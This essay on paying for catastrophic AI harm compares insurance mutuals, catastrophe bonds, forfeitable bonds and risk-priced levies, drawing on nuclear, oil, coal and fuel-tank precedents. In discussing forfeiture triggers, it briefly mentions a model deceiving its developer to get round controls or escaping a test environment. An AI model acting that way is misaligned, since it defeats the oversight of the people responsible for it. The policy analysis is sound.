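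A developer that can't buy compulsory insurance can't legally deploy its system. That is the right result for the hypothetical system, which does more expected harm than good. But the same rule would stop a system that earned $5 billion, even though its benefits would greatly exceed the $500 million of expected harm that remained with the safeguard in place. Insurers dislike risks they can't measure, so their refusal to sell is only weak evidence that a system is too dangerous.

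Trout wants governments to avoid this result by encouraging developers to found a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers won't, the government could make existing insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that no single insurer will take. Trout expects the pool to charge more than the mutual and do less to prevent accidents, which would give developers a reason to prefer the mutual.

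The members of a mutual would pay premiums in advance and get back whatever the mutual didn't need for claims. Each would lose money if another member caused a disaster, so they would have a reason to inspect one another. They could also lend the mutual their engineers, who understand the technology far better than an ordinary insurer's staff. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund shared research. All three authors work for AIUC.

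A mutual can set premiums according to risk if its members share what they know, but its members are competitors with secrets to protect. They also share an interest in lenient rules. Trout warns that under a negligence rule, an insurer with no competitors may try to keep industry standards low, because courts often compare a defendant's conduct with what the rest of the industry does. Strict liability removes the advantage of keeping those standards low.

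The mutual could pay claims only until its reserves and any further contributions from members ran out. If ten developers contributed $2 billion each, it could pay $20 billion. To provide the $300 billion required in the running example, each would have to contribute $30 billion.

### The nuclear scheme

The United States has combined private insurance with an industry pool for nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because nobody would insure them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, limited the total that victims could claim and promised government money above what private insurers could pay. Congress later replaced most of that government money with payments from the industry.

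The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance for each site, an amount set in 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this second layer would raise about $15 billion. A surcharge for legal costs can bring the total for both layers to roughly $16 billion. Liability ends there, and Congress has to decide whether to pay for the rest.

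ANI sells the first layer, and inspections affect what an owner pays for it. In the second layer, the owner of a safe reactor owes as much as the owner of a dangerous one. But owners have a reason to watch one another, because each may have to pay for someone else's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once got a utility's two most senior executives removed by taking its ignored warnings to the board and the federal regulator.

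Trout thinks AI developers should face similar rules. They would be strictly liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Nobody else would be liable, and developers would have to insure up to a fixed limit. Making one party liable reduces lawsuits and lets insurers concentrate their capacity on that party. The limit keeps premiums affordable. Trout argues that it would reduce safety only a little, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, and a limit set well above the developer's own assets would still make it pay more than it does today.

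Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which a higher cap would probably reduce AI development without making it more careful. In the running example, however, raising the cap from $200 billion to $400 billion would make the hypothetical developer buy the safeguard, and raising it to $800 billion would stop a deployment that does more harm than good.

Weil's approach suggests that liability should not be capped. A cap at the insurable amount would excuse developers from paying in full for the largest catastrophes, where he thinks most of the expected harm lies. Victims or taxpayers would bear the rest, which would in effect subsidize the most dangerous systems.

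A federal regulator also licenses every nuclear reactor and can order it to shut down, so safety never depended on insurance alone. AI developers have no such regulator. Trout is right that the nuclear scheme produced effective inspections, but its upper layer has never had to pay, so its ability to cover a catastrophe is untested. The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Most of the damage from a similar accident in the United States would be above the scheme's cap.

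### Sharing the bill afterwards

Under Friedman's shared residual liability, the leading AI companies would pay what a bankrupt rival could not. This works like the second layer of nuclear liability coverage, except that it sets no fixed payment for each member. Companies would pay nothing until a disaster happened.

Companies facing such a bill might prepare for it by setting up a mutual. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares this with the mutuals of large American law firms, which insure together although they compete fiercely and could buy commercial insurance. A mutual would improve on Friedman's rule because it could turn an uncertain future bill into a premium that depended on each member's precautions. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes that developers would first need private insurance and then share losses through an industry pool, which the federal government would cover against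 the largest losses.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let investors, who have far more money than insurers, take on some of the risk. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest every year. If a specified disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose some or all of it. Because the money would be set aside in advance, the payment wouldn't depend on whether the developer or an insurer survived.

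The interest would have to be high, since nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want to earn that back plus four to six times as much again, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the total could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

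To reward safety, part of the interest would depend on an index of each developer's precautions, compiled with help from independent auditors. At first, even a perfect score that eliminated the $10 million payment would save a developer only a twentieth of the cost of the hypothetical safeguard. With $5 billion of bonds, each of the five developers would pay $100 million to $140 million a year, and a safeguard that halved the payment would save $50 million to $70 million.

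The contract also has to define what counts as a disaster. Investors could pay when a court awards damages, but victims might wait for years. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would be faster and wouldn't need a working court, but someone would have to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A bond that paid when AI losses across the industry passed a certain level would avoid arguments about who was to blame, but careful developers would help pay for losses that careless ones caused.

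Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to crash, so bonds covering AI disasters would lose money just when investors' other holdings did. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors disliked the uncertainty, as insurers do.

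### Where private cover ends

| Arrangement | Who pays, and when | Does safety lower the payment? | Where cover ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear scheme, first layer | The reactor's owner, in yearly premiums | Yes, through inspections | $500 million per site |
| Nuclear scheme, second layer | All reactor owners, after an accident | No | About $16 billion, including the first layer |
| Developers' mutual | Its members, mainly in advance | Yes, if they can assess one another | The mutual's reserves and members' further contributions |
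| Shared residual liability | The surviving developers, after a disaster | Only if the formula measures safety | The industry's combined assets |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer pays interest yearly, and investors pay after a disaster | Yes, if the safety index is accurate | $350 million to $500 million at first, perhaps $5 billion later |

A developer with $20 billion of insurance and sole use of $5 billion of bonds would still be $275 billion short of the cover it would need for a fair premium to persuade it to buy the safeguard. The industry could supply the difference only from its own assets, which a disaster would have reduced. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers, brokers or AIUC, expect governments to provide most of the cover for losses on this scale. Free government cover would give developers no reason to be careful, so the government would have to charge each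 developer a fee based on its risk, which would work much like a levy.

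## Requiring bonds or locked-up capital

If insurers can't supply enough cover, a government could require the developer to put up its own money as a bond, which it would forfeit if a stated event occurred. American drilling and mining companies already have to post bonds because some go bankrupt before cleaning up their sites. Their record is the best evidence of how bonds work in practice.

### Escrow, guarantees and minimum capital

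The simplest bond is cash or safe securities held in escrow by an independent custodian. The developer can't spend the money or pay it out to shareholders, and other creditors can't take it. But if the hypothetical developer moved its existing $100 billion into escrow, it would have no more to lose than before. To have $400 billion at stake, enough to make the $200 million safeguard worth buying, it would have to raise another $300 billion from investors. If they bought shares, the owners would stand to lose the full $400 billion. If they lent the money, the lenders would bear most of the loss, and the developer would become more careful only if they charged it less interest for being safe.

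The developer could instead buy a guarantee from a surety, a company that promises to pay if the developer doesn't. Oil companies on federal land may provide cash or a surety's guarantee, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). Unlike an insurer, a surety normally expects its customer to pay it back. A developer bankrupted by a trillion-dollar disaster couldn't, so a surety would find $300 billion of cover as hard to provide as an insurer would.

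A minimum capital requirement obliges a company to own more than it owes by a set amount, as banks must. The company can keep using the money, for example to build data centres, so the requirement costs less than escrow. But it is also less reliable, because data centres might lose much of their value after an AI disaster.

### The cost of locking up money

Suppose investors expect a return of 9 percent a year and money in escrow earns 4 percent. At that 5 percent gap, locking up $400 billion costs $20 billion a year. Even a one-year bond would cost 20 times the $1 billion of expected harm. The hypothetical system earns only $600 million, so the developer would not deploy it, which is the right result. But the bond would also stop an equally risky system that earned $15 billion.

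A 5 percent gap may be too high. Investors demand high returns from AI companies because the companies are risky, but a company that holds $400 billion in government securities is a safer investment, so its investors should accept a lower return on that part of their money. Even a gap of 0.5 percent, though, would cost $2 billion a year. Since the safeguard leaves society $300 million better off, a one-year bond whose only benefit was to secure the safeguard would be worthwhile only if the gap were below 0.075 percent.

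Oil drillers face the same cost. High bonds "tie up significant amounts of capital in an unproductive capacity", according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a proposal to reduce the bonds that drillers must provide on federal land.

A smaller bond can work if the developer is more likely to forfeit it. Suppose it would forfeit the bond after a near miss, and the safeguard halves the chance of one. If that chance is 1 percent, a $30 billion bond, added to the $100 billion the developer already stands to lose in a catastrophe, is enough to make it buy the safeguard. Locking up $30 billion would still cost $1.5 billion a year. If the chance is 10 percent, a $3 billion bond is enough and costs $150 million a year. Bonds are therefore much cheaper for dangers with frequent near misses.

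### Forfeiting the bond and getting it back

A regulator can declare a bond forfeited after a near miss even if nobody was hurt and nobody sues. Each forfeiture could therefore be smaller than a punitive award with the same effect, since it wouldn't have to make up for near misses that never reached court.

The forfeiture event should be easy to verify and closely connected with the danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, contains a definition of a "critical safety incident" that could serve as a starting point. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, three kinds of incident count even if they do no harm:

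- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, other than in a test designed to provoke this
- the developer loses control of a model

Theft of a model's weights is fairly easy to define, but developers and regulators could argue for years about whether a model that briefly escaped a test environment was out of control. The bill also defines risk reduction as "acceptable" if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Failing that standard would be a poor trigger for forfeiture, because nobody can measure the benefits or the risk precisely.

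Somebody also has to decide whether the event that triggers forfeiture has happened. A regulator could decide quickly, but the developer would want a right of appeal and might argue that a huge forfeiture was an excessive fine, which the Constitution forbids. The regulator might also hesitate to ruin a company whose systems the government uses. A published scale of smaller forfeitures would be a more believable threat than a single $400 billion forfeiture. The scale could also set higher charges for incidents the developer tried to hide, since hiding them would otherwise be the cheapest way to keep the bond.

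An oil company gets its bond back once it has plugged its wells and restored the land, but AI systems have no clear end point. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. If the regulator returned the bond after a year, the developer would have less reason to worry about dangers that appeared later. Holding a $400 billion bond for longer would add $20 billion to its cost each year.

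If the custodian keeps the bond until a regulator approves its return, the developer loses the money even in a disaster that destroys the regulator. This is an advantage over a lawsuit, which needs a working court.

A bond forfeited only on extinction deters no more than a lawsuit would. If everyone dies, the developer's owners lose nothing by forfeiting $400 billion, because they could not have spent it anyway. A bond can reduce the risk of extinction only if the developer forfeits it for something that happens earlier.

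### A bond in a race to deploy

Competition may lead developers to deploy a system they consider too dangerous. Tan (2026) models this problem in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and finds that a bond could reduce it.

In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The first to deploy, called the leader, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and each player loses *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

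leader = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. A player will deploy as soon as the prize is worth more than *I*/*π*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the investment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. A player deploys once the prize reaches $111 billion. The prize would have to reach $222 billion to also cover that player's own expected losses from a catastrophe, and $333 billion to cover both players' expected losses. Tan calls the range between $111 billion and $222 billion the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect a net loss.

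Now suppose the leader has to post a bond *L* before deploying and forfeits it if the system is misaligned. The follower doesn't pay, so the bond affects the decision, and the leader waits until the prize reaches

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*L*) / *π*

A $400 billion bond raises this threshold from $111 billion to $156 billion. A $2 trillion bond raises it to $333 billion, the right level for both players together. Tan calls this a "double liability rule" because the bond is 2*D*, the total harm to the two players. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but points out that even a smaller bond raises the threshold.

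The equation doesn't match the bond that Tan describes. In the description, the developer forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the equation, it loses the money only if the system is misaligned. If forfeiture is certain, the bond can be much smaller, because a certain penalty has to equal only the expected harm. A $200 billion bond would then discourage uncertified deployment as much as $2 trillion does in the equation, and $1 billion would be enough for the hypothetical developer instead of $1 trillion. But a developer with a certificate would forfeit nothing, so safety would depend on how well the certifier judged the risk.

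The model also relies on strong assumptions. One is that a player who waits alone makes nobody safer, because the other player will deploy an equally risky system. If the rival is years behind, waiting does reduce the danger, and Tan agrees that reliable monitoring of rivals could slow the race for this reason. Another assumption is that the chance that a system is safe depends only on how long the players wait, so a bond in the model can delay deployment but can't lead anyone to choose a better safeguard. The model also leaves out the cost of locking up the money and assumes an authority that both players obey. If only the United States required a bond, a Chinese developer could deploy first.

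Tan acknowledges that a leader who expects to dominate the world might be willing to lose the bond, and so also recommends sharing the prize. Tan agrees that a penalty triggered by extinction is useless, but argues that developers can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of losing the bond discourages both kinds of failure. This is plausible if developers think a survivable failure is reasonably likely. The model doesn't estimate the actual prize or risk, so it can't show how much a bond of a given size would slow the real race.

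### The Texas bond requirement

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), a study of oil and gas producers in Texas, provides the best evidence that bonds change behaviour. Texas had required bonds from only some operators since 1991, and a law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all of them. The bonds were small. *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, by the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody, lists them as $25,000 for an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

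Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare output between operators that already had bonds and similar operators that did not yet need them. For exits and environmental damage, Boomhower compared the periods before and after the change, and used Louisiana as a check.

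| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Operators leaving the industry in a year | From 9.2 to 14.9 percent |
| The same, for the smallest fifth | From 16.5 to 28.3 percent |
| The same, for the largest fifth | From 7.0 to 7.1 percent |
| Abandoned, unplugged wells per lease, among departing operators | Down 65 percent |
| Violations of rules on water protection and well plugging | Down 25 percent |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) | Down 69 percent, or 51 percent relative to Louisiana |

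Oil and gas output from the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. The blowout figures are the least certain, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual companies. The other rule changes in Texas at the time were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely to explain the results.

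The effects are surprisingly large for such small bonds. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from an abandoned well at $120,000, but an operator with 10 wells had to provide only $2,500 per well. The effects were probably large because operators had to persuade somebody to back them. As the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains, insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record. The drillers with the worst records left the industry.

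A surety might screen AI developers in the same way, but it would have no comparable record of past violations to judge them by and would be guaranteeing billions of dollars rather than thousands.

Bonds can also encourage companies to transfer their riskiest assets to others. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning oil and gas wells tend to go to companies with lower revenue, and that new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might similarly sell a dangerous model to a small company. To prevent this, the size of the bond should depend on the model's risk, so that the buyer would have to post as much as the seller.

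### Bonds that are too small

Governments often set bonds far below the cost they are meant to cover. On federal land, the minimum bond for all of a driller's wells in one state stayed at $25,000 from 1951 to 2024, regardless of the number of wells. In 2018 the average bond was $2,122 per well, and 84 percent of the bonds that could be matched to wells were probably too small, according to *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

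Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates that by 2023 the average bond was $3,873 per well, against an average clean-up cost of $71,000. A driller with no other assets at risk could therefore save about $67,000 per well by forfeiting the bond instead of cleaning up. In 2024 the government raised the statewide minimum bond to $500,000. It has since delayed the compliance deadline to June 2027, and in June 2026 it proposed cutting the minimum back to $25,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that this cut could leave taxpayers with $6.2 billion of clean-up costs.

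The Bureau of Land Management replies that it can still raise individual bonds when it reviews them, and that it now requires full cover from drillers with more than half their wells idle. But GAO found, according to Petroleum News, that the bureau had not obtained a larger bond in most cases where a review called for one. A fixed bond amount would go out of date much faster for AI than for oil wells, so a law would need to raise the bond automatically as systems became more dangerous.

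### Companies that guarantee themselves

Some American coal companies have put up no money in advance to clean up their mines. Under an arrangement called self-bonding, a company that passes a test of financial strength only has to promise to pay for the cleanup. If the company goes out of business first, the promise becomes an "uncollectible 'I.O.U.'", according to *Now is the time to end self-bonding*, a report by WORC, which campaigns against the practice.

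The three largest coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. WORC puts their self-bonds at $2.3 billion, while Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) puts them at about $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. For comparison, all the bonds and promises covering American coal mines totaled about $10.2 billion in 2017, according to Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018).

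Regulators were supposed to test the coal companies' finances regularly and demand a proper bond from any company whose finances weakened. But a company that fails the test is already short of money and may be unable to buy a bond. Audubon's *Here's the Ugly Mess Coal's Decline Could Leave Behind* attributes this problem to a system designed for a financially healthy industry.

A leading AI developer might be worth more than $1 trillion and would easily pass a financial test, so it could make a strong case for guaranteeing itself. But a catastrophe could destroy that value in days, leaving the regulator no time to demand a bond. In 2018, GAO advised Congress to consider ending this practice, known as self-bonding, for coal mines, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

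## Setting a levy on expected harm

A levy can be much smaller than a bond because the developer pays a levy for certain but loses a bond only if something goes wrong. The hypothetical developer would have to put $400 billion at stake to make its $200 million safeguard worth buying, and locking up that much could cost $20 billion a year. A levy of less than $1 billion would have the same effect, provided it goes down when the developer installs the safeguard. Setting the levy is difficult because somebody has to estimate the risk before any harm has happened.

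### The harm that liability leaves uncovered

A developer that spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing a disaster. If the harm *H* exceeds its ability to pay, *W*, liability makes it expect to pay *p*(*x*)*W*. Other people bear the rest of the expected harm, so the levy should be

levy = *p*(*x*)(*H* − *W*)

The developer's total expected cost is then

*x* + *p*(*x*)*W* + *p*(*x*)(*H* − *W*) = *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

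which is also the total cost to society. The developer therefore takes as much care as one rich enough to pay for everything, and it doesn't pay for any harm twice.

In the running example, the levy is $900 million without the safeguard and $450 million with it. The safeguard also reduces the developer's expected damages by $50 million, so it saves the developer $500 million in total and would be worth buying for $200 million. But the safeguard, the remaining levy and the remaining liability would together cost $700 million, and the system would earn only $600 million. The developer therefore drops the system, which is also the better outcome for society. If an equally risky system earned $900 million, the developer would go ahead with it and use the safeguard.

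The levy rises when a developer shields its assets. If the developer moved the system into a subsidiary with $5 billion in assets, its expected damages would fall by $95 million and its levy would rise by the same amount, so it would gain nothing. If it instead bought $20 billion of insurance, the levy would fall by $20 million, the fair premium for that cover. The levy should also fall by any punitive damages the developer expected to pay after near misses.

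If victims sue with probability *q*, the developer expects to pay *qW* per disaster and the levy becomes *p*(*x*)(*H* − *qW*). For a developer that could pay in full, this gives Shavell's rule that the tax should equal the expected harm for which nobody sues. Nobody can sue after extinction, so *q* is zero and the levy equals the whole expected harm. Shavell would keep full liability alongside the tax because damages depend on the harm each injurer causes, while a tax reflects only the differences between injurers that the authority can see.

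What to subtract is less obvious for a company worth far more than its cash. Victims might have collected up to $200 billion from Anthropic in late 2026, but its owners had $1.5 trillion to lose. If a $1 trillion disaster drove its customers to rival companies, the rivals would gain roughly what the business lost. Society would then lose only the $1 trillion, which is less than the owners already had at stake, so a levy would serve no purpose. But if governments responded by banning such systems, society would lose the value of the business too. The levy should then subtract only the $200 billion, which makes it $800 million for a 1 in 1,000 risk. Subtracting only what victims could collect is more cautious, and it keeps the levy from shrinking whenever AI shares rise.

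### Why the levy has to fall with the risk

A flat levy of $900 million would discourage deployment but would not give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard, which would still save it only $50 million in expected damages.

| The system earns | Liability alone | Flat levy of $900 million | Risk-priced levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Deploys without the safeguard | Does not deploy | Does not deploy |
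| $900 million | Deploys without the safeguard | Does not deploy | Deploys with the safeguard |
| $1.2 billion | Deploys without the safeguard | Deploys without the safeguard | Deploys with the safeguard |

The risk-priced levy gives the best result for society in all three cases. The flat levy does so only in the first.

A lower flat levy could do more damage. If the levy were $450 million, the right rate for a careful developer, a developer would skip the safeguard and deploy the system that earns $600 million. Society would be $400 million worse off. Shavell found that an authority that can't observe precautions should set the tax as if nobody took any.

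A flat levy also charges safe and dangerous systems the same amount. Suppose half of them leave $100 million of expected harm uncovered and half leave $1.7 billion. A levy of $900 million, the average, would stop a fairly safe system that earned $500 million but not a dangerous one that earned $1.5 billion.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

American filling stations once moved from a flat charge for leak coverage to one based on risk. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, which can poison drinking water. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to pay for the leaks. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whether it was new or rusting, and fuel taxes supplied most of the money.

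By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer's premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan and Illinois before and after the change. Michigan's rate fell from 6.51 to 2.56 leaks a year per 100 sites, while Illinois's fell from 5.23 to 2.82. The difference between the two declines was 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which would have cost some $400 million to clean up.

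Filling stations closed at about the same rate in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had been leakier than those that closed in Illinois. This accounted for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. The other half came from stations that stayed open but removed some of their tanks. The premiums gave owners a reason to act early. Yin and colleagues calculate that replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year sooner cost an owner about $2,700 and saved about $3,300 in premiums, but saved nothing under a state fund.

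Michigan began with older and leakier tanks, so it had more room to improve. The average price of cover also rose steeply, and some owners may have removed tanks because cover cost more, whether or not the price reflected risk. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study in nine other states that later closed their funds. The result is still good evidence that companies respond when a charge depends on their own precautions. It is weaker evidence that anyone could set such a charge for AI, because the tank insurers could check a tank's age and construction and had thousands of past leaks to learn from.

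The same industry shows why it helps to charge firms in advance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that fines after a leak gave small firms too little incentive to prevent one, because they could avoid paying by declaring bankruptcy.

### Choosing the taxable event

A legislature first has to decide what triggers the levy. Trout would charge a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Large training runs are easy to define and hard to hide, but much of the danger depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether the company keeps the model to itself or lets anybody download it.

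If the levy applied only at public release, a developer could use a dangerous model internally without paying. The legislature could avoid both problems by charging for each stage separately. If training and internal use accounted for a tenth of the hypothetical developer's risk, the developer would owe $90 million for that stage and $810 million at release. A developer that abandoned a system after alarming test results would not owe the $810 million.

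The legislature also has to decide who pays. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes taxing the AI system instead of its owner, because companies such as Google do many other things. The law would treat the system as a legal person and hold the owner fully liable for any system without its own separate company, so every owner would create one. This might suit everyday harms, but in a catastrophe victims would have less to collect, and the levy would have to rise to make up the difference.

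Avi-Yonah would let countries tax AI according to where its users are, because programmers and servers can move. A country with a fifth of the hypothetical developer's users would then charge $180 million, or $90 million with the safeguard. If no other country charged the levy, the safeguard would save the developer $90 million in levy and $50 million in expected damages, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not buy it. It would buy the safeguard only if countries with at least a third of its users charged the levy. A country with a large market could instead charge the full levy to any developer that wanted to sell there, but if two countries did so without coordinating, the developer would pay twice.

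### Measuring risk without a unit like a ton of carbon

A carbon tax can charge by the ton because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whoever emits it. Weil's main objection to an AI risk tax is that AI has no such unit. He told AXRP that two systems of the same size can pose very different risks, so the tax should target "misalignment", not AI in general.

The objection is convincing when a levy is based on the things that are easiest to measure. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists possible taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions and on the number of calculations a company uses. The hypothetical safeguard might not reduce any of these, and any extra testing it involved would increase them. Trout suggests "effective compute", which adjusts the number of calculations for improvements in algorithms. This is a better guide to what a model can do, but it still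 doesn't reflect safeguards.

In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem*, Shavell (2011) makes a similar criticism of corrective taxes in general. It is usually impractical for a tax to reflect everything that affects the risk, which helps explain why governments use such taxes mainly against pollution.

Avi-Yonah would base the tax on an index instead of a single unit. The index would score each AI system for each kind of harm, using measures such as how often it invents facts or how much copyrighted material it was trained on. It would be modeled on the ratings that investors use to judge companies' environmental and social records, and officials could adjust it as the technology changed.

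An index of catastrophic risk might combine tests of a model's dangerous abilities with checks on its security and monitoring. But there are no catastrophes to check the index against, the way a score for invented facts can be checked against a model's actual errors. The index could probably rank systems by danger, but converting the ranking into a dollar amount would require an estimate of probability, such as the one Weil would have evaluators make for punitive damages.

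Weil also argues against the tax on other grounds. He told AXRP that if the authorities could assess a system's risk accurately before deployment, they could simply decide whether to allow it. But a good decision also depends on the system's benefits, which the developer usually knows better. With the safeguard, the hypothetical system leaves $500 million of expected harm whether it earns $600 million or $5 billion. With a levy, the developer would deploy it only in the second case, and the regulator wouldn't need to know how much it earns. Weil concedes that uncertainty about benefits might be a reason to have a tax.

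### Reductions for safeguards

The authority could start with the rate for a system without safeguards and lower it when the developer showed that its precautions worked, which would give the developer a reason to produce the evidence. As with an insurance premium, the hypothetical developer would buy the safeguard even if it received only a third of the reduction that the safeguard justified, so the authority could be fairly sceptical without removing the incentive. If it was too sceptical, however, it would also stop some worthwhile systems.

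A levy also rewards safeguards that limit the damage, which liability often fails to do. A shutdown mechanism that halved the $1 trillion loss would save the hypothetical developer nothing in damages, but it would cut the levy from $900 million to $400 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $500 million for the mechanism, which is what it is worth to society.

Subsidies for safety spending would be simpler. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposes a tax credit for safety research, together with corrective taxes and surcharges on unsafe AI. A credit alone would have to cover three quarters of the hypothetical safeguard's $200 million cost, because under liability the safeguard is worth only $50 million to the developer. The credit would also pay just as much for an equally expensive safeguard that did nothing. Arbel recognises that tax officials would have to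 tell real safety work from "safety-washing".

Reductions have the same weakness if nobody checks that the safeguards are still in use. Michigan's neighbours officially required tank owners to meet technical standards before the state funds would pay for a leak. But a federal official told Yin and colleagues that states often did not enforce such conditions, partly because refusing to pay would have delayed the clean-up. Officials might be just as reluctant to raise the levy on an important AI company during a product launch.

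### When to collect the levy and when to revise it

A developer that paid the whole levy at once could claim the reduction and then neglect the safeguard. Instalments would prevent this. If the 1 in 1,000 risk covers a year of use, the hypothetical developer would owe $75 million a month without the safeguard and $37.5 million with it. If it switched the safeguard off after six months, its payments would double from then on.

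Trout would revise the fee scale at regular intervals, perhaps every year, and keep it fixed in between so that developers could plan. AI changes so fast that a scale based only on a model's size would soon be out of date. Fees based on test results would rise as models became more dangerous, even between revisions.

A levy has an advantage over liability when developers underestimate their risk. Suppose the hypothetical developer believes that its risk is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. Even if the developer could pay the full $1 trillion, liability would make the safeguard worth only $50 million to it. A levy based on the regulator's estimate would fall by $450 million if the developer adopted the safeguard.

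But optimism can distort a developer's decision whether to test a system before release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can first try its system on a limited group of users. An optimistic developer expects the results to be reassuring. The regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is, so no tax on expected or actual harm reliably leads it to the right amount of testing. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either permit release or require a limited trial, then use any trial results to decide on wider release. They note that Joshua Gans found a tax could achieve the best outcome in a model without these hidden differences of belief. A legislature could require a trial and still charge a levy on whatever risk remained.

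### Trout's indemnity programme

Trout combines several of these steps in a proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program. Every developer that trained a model above the threshold would have to join. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and the probabilities would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. The government would charge a fee for each training run and act as insurer for disasters that nobody else could cover. Trout describes the programme as, "from another angle, a Pigouvian tax". Trout contrasts its fees with those the government used to charge nuclear plants for similar protection, which depended on a plant's maximum power output, not on how carefully it was run.

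The fee would have to reflect which losses the government covered. If the government paid only for losses above the hypothetical developer's $100 billion, the right fee would be $900 million. If it also covered the first $100 billion, the developer would lose nothing in a disaster, so the fee would have to be $1 billion.

For the fee to work properly, the experts must also assess each developer's own system. In Trout's example, they estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. Suppose ten developers each run a 1 in 1,000 risk and pay the same fee based on the average. If one of them bought the safeguard, the average risk would fall by only 5 percent. That developer would save $45 million in fees and $50 million in expected damages, too little to justify the $200 million cost, while its nine rivals would save $405 million in fees between them.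 Trout mentions individual fees but does not explain how experts would learn about each company's safeguards.

Trout would give the programme an expiry date, or require private companies to take on more of the risk as they became able to. This would make the government reconsider the programme instead of letting it run indefinitely.

### Apocalypse insurance and the sale of permission

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares presents a similar idea in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. He argues that endangering other people without being able to pay for the harm is an indirect form of theft, and that if the harm would kill everyone, the developer has to pay them beforehand. If a life is valued at $10 million, a developer who imposes a one in a million risk of death would owe each person $10.

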